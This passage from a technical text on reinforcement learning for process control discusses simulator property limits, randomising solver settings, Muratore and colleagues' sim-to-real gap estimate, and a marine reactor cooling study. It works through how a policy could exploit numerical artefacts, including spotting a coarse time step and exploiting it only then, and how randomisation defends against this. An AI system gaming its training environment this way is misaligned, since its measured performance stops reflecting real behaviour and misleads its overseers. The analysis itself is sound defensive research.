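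Limiting the policy to states within the range where the property formulas were fitted prevents many property errors, but it can exclude profitable operation. If a furnace runs best at 1,200 K and its heat-capacity formula was fitted only up to 1,000 K, a formula that covers 1,200 K is more useful than a penalty for exceeding 1,000 K. Near a phase change, a solver may fail where the plant runs safely, so the engineer should try a more reliable flash algorithm before ruling out the region. The limit then applies only where neither data nor a trustworthy calculation is available.

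Randomising solver settings makes an exploit less dependable. The program could choose the time step, tolerance, flash algorithm and property package at random for each episode. Suppose an exploit gains 8 points under one setting and loses 3 under the others. If that setting appears in a quarter of the episodes, the average effect is

$$0.25 \times 8 - 0.75 \times 3 = -0.25$$

and training has no reason to keep the exploit. If the setting appears in half the episodes, the average gain is 2.5 points and the exploit pays. An exploit that costs nothing under the other settings pays at any frequency. A policy that can see past measurements might also recognise a coarse time step from jagged readings and use the exploit only then.

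Randomising physical parameters, such as heat-transfer coefficients, protects against a different error and can create new numerical problems. For example, a smaller vessel volume may make a previously safe time step unstable, as in the drained vessel. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that very broad randomisation can make a policy too cautious and less precise, even on the nominal robot. It recommends randomising within plausible ranges and testing on settings kept out of training. A process engineer could similarly keep one integrator and one property package out of training and test the policy on them.

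### Estimating how well a policy will transfer

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) extended their group's estimate of simulation optimisation bias and tested the method on hardware. The algorithm still compares a candidate policy with reference policies on the references' own batches of simulators, with the same starting states and measurement noise for both.

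Each reference has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used for the comparison. The estimated gap $\hat G_n$, from $n$ simulators, therefore tends to exceed the true gap $G$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G_n(\theta_c)] = G(\theta_c) + b_n, \qquad b_n \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_c$ are the candidate's parameters and $b_n$ is the simulation optimisation bias, the amount by which the best score on $n$ simulators overstates the best achievable score over all simulators. The bias shrinks as $n$ grows. The estimate is therefore conservative if training finds the best possible references. In practice, a reference sometimes did worse than the candidate. The algorithm then substituted a better reference if it had one, or set the difference to zero.

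The hardware tests used a ball on a tilting plate and a pole balanced on a cart. Policies trained on a single model solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Most trials with policies from randomised training succeeded. Some of these policies came from another randomisation method that does not calculate the gap, so the results are stronger evidence for randomisation than for the gap estimate.

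The estimate takes a lot of computation because every round trains one candidate and all its references. Five rounds with ten references each would take 55 training runs. Muratore and colleagues note that the references can train in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

For a process controller, an engineer could include tolerances, flash algorithms and property packages among the randomised parameters. A large gap would then suggest that the policy depends on them. This extension is untested and, like the original method, it assumes that the real system resembles one of the randomised simulators. If every simulator omits a side reaction that occurs in the real process, trying more tolerances will not correct the omission.

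Some methods use real data to choose the range of simulators a policy trains on. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a two-level approach in which an inner loop trains a policy on simulators drawn from a distribution of parameters, and an outer loop adjusts that distribution to raise the policy's real-world return. A plant could rarely run the experiments the outer loop needs, but its historical records could help rule out parameter values that do not match its behaviour.

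### Robustness to wrong readings and wrong models

A policy can withstand one kind of error and remain vulnerable to another. In *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues trained a policy to respond to the loss of a submarine reactor's coolant pump. Without the pump, a weaker flow continues because warm water rises and cool water sinks. Their model, built in the simulation tool Simscape, had two connected legs, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters representing the reactor. The reward was one point for each heater kept on, with a penalty when the water became too hot.

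To make the policy robust, the training program changed the policy's temperature readings by up to 1 K, choosing changes that made the best action as uncertain as possible. After an initial transient, the trained policy kept the water below the limit even with errors of 4 K. As the errors grew, its reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained without them.

The tests changed the sensor readings but not the simulator, although Montana and colleagues describe the result as robustness to modelling errors. A policy that tolerates a thermometer error of 4 K could still rely on a wrong boiling calculation or a time step that hides a temperature peak. The tests do provide useful evidence about how a policy handles faulty sensors, which it would also meet on a real plant.

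They also mapped the policy's actions over a range of temperatures and approximated them with a decision tree, which matched the policy's choices up to 97% of the time. In this map, the policy turned on all the heaters when the two legs had very different temperatures. The simulated physics prevented such differences, so training never discouraged the action. If a real cooling loop could reach those temperatures after a blockage, the policy would add heat at a dangerous moment. An engineer checking a process controller should therefore map the policy's actions somewhat beyond the simulated states, particularly where the simulator's limits come from an uncertain model.
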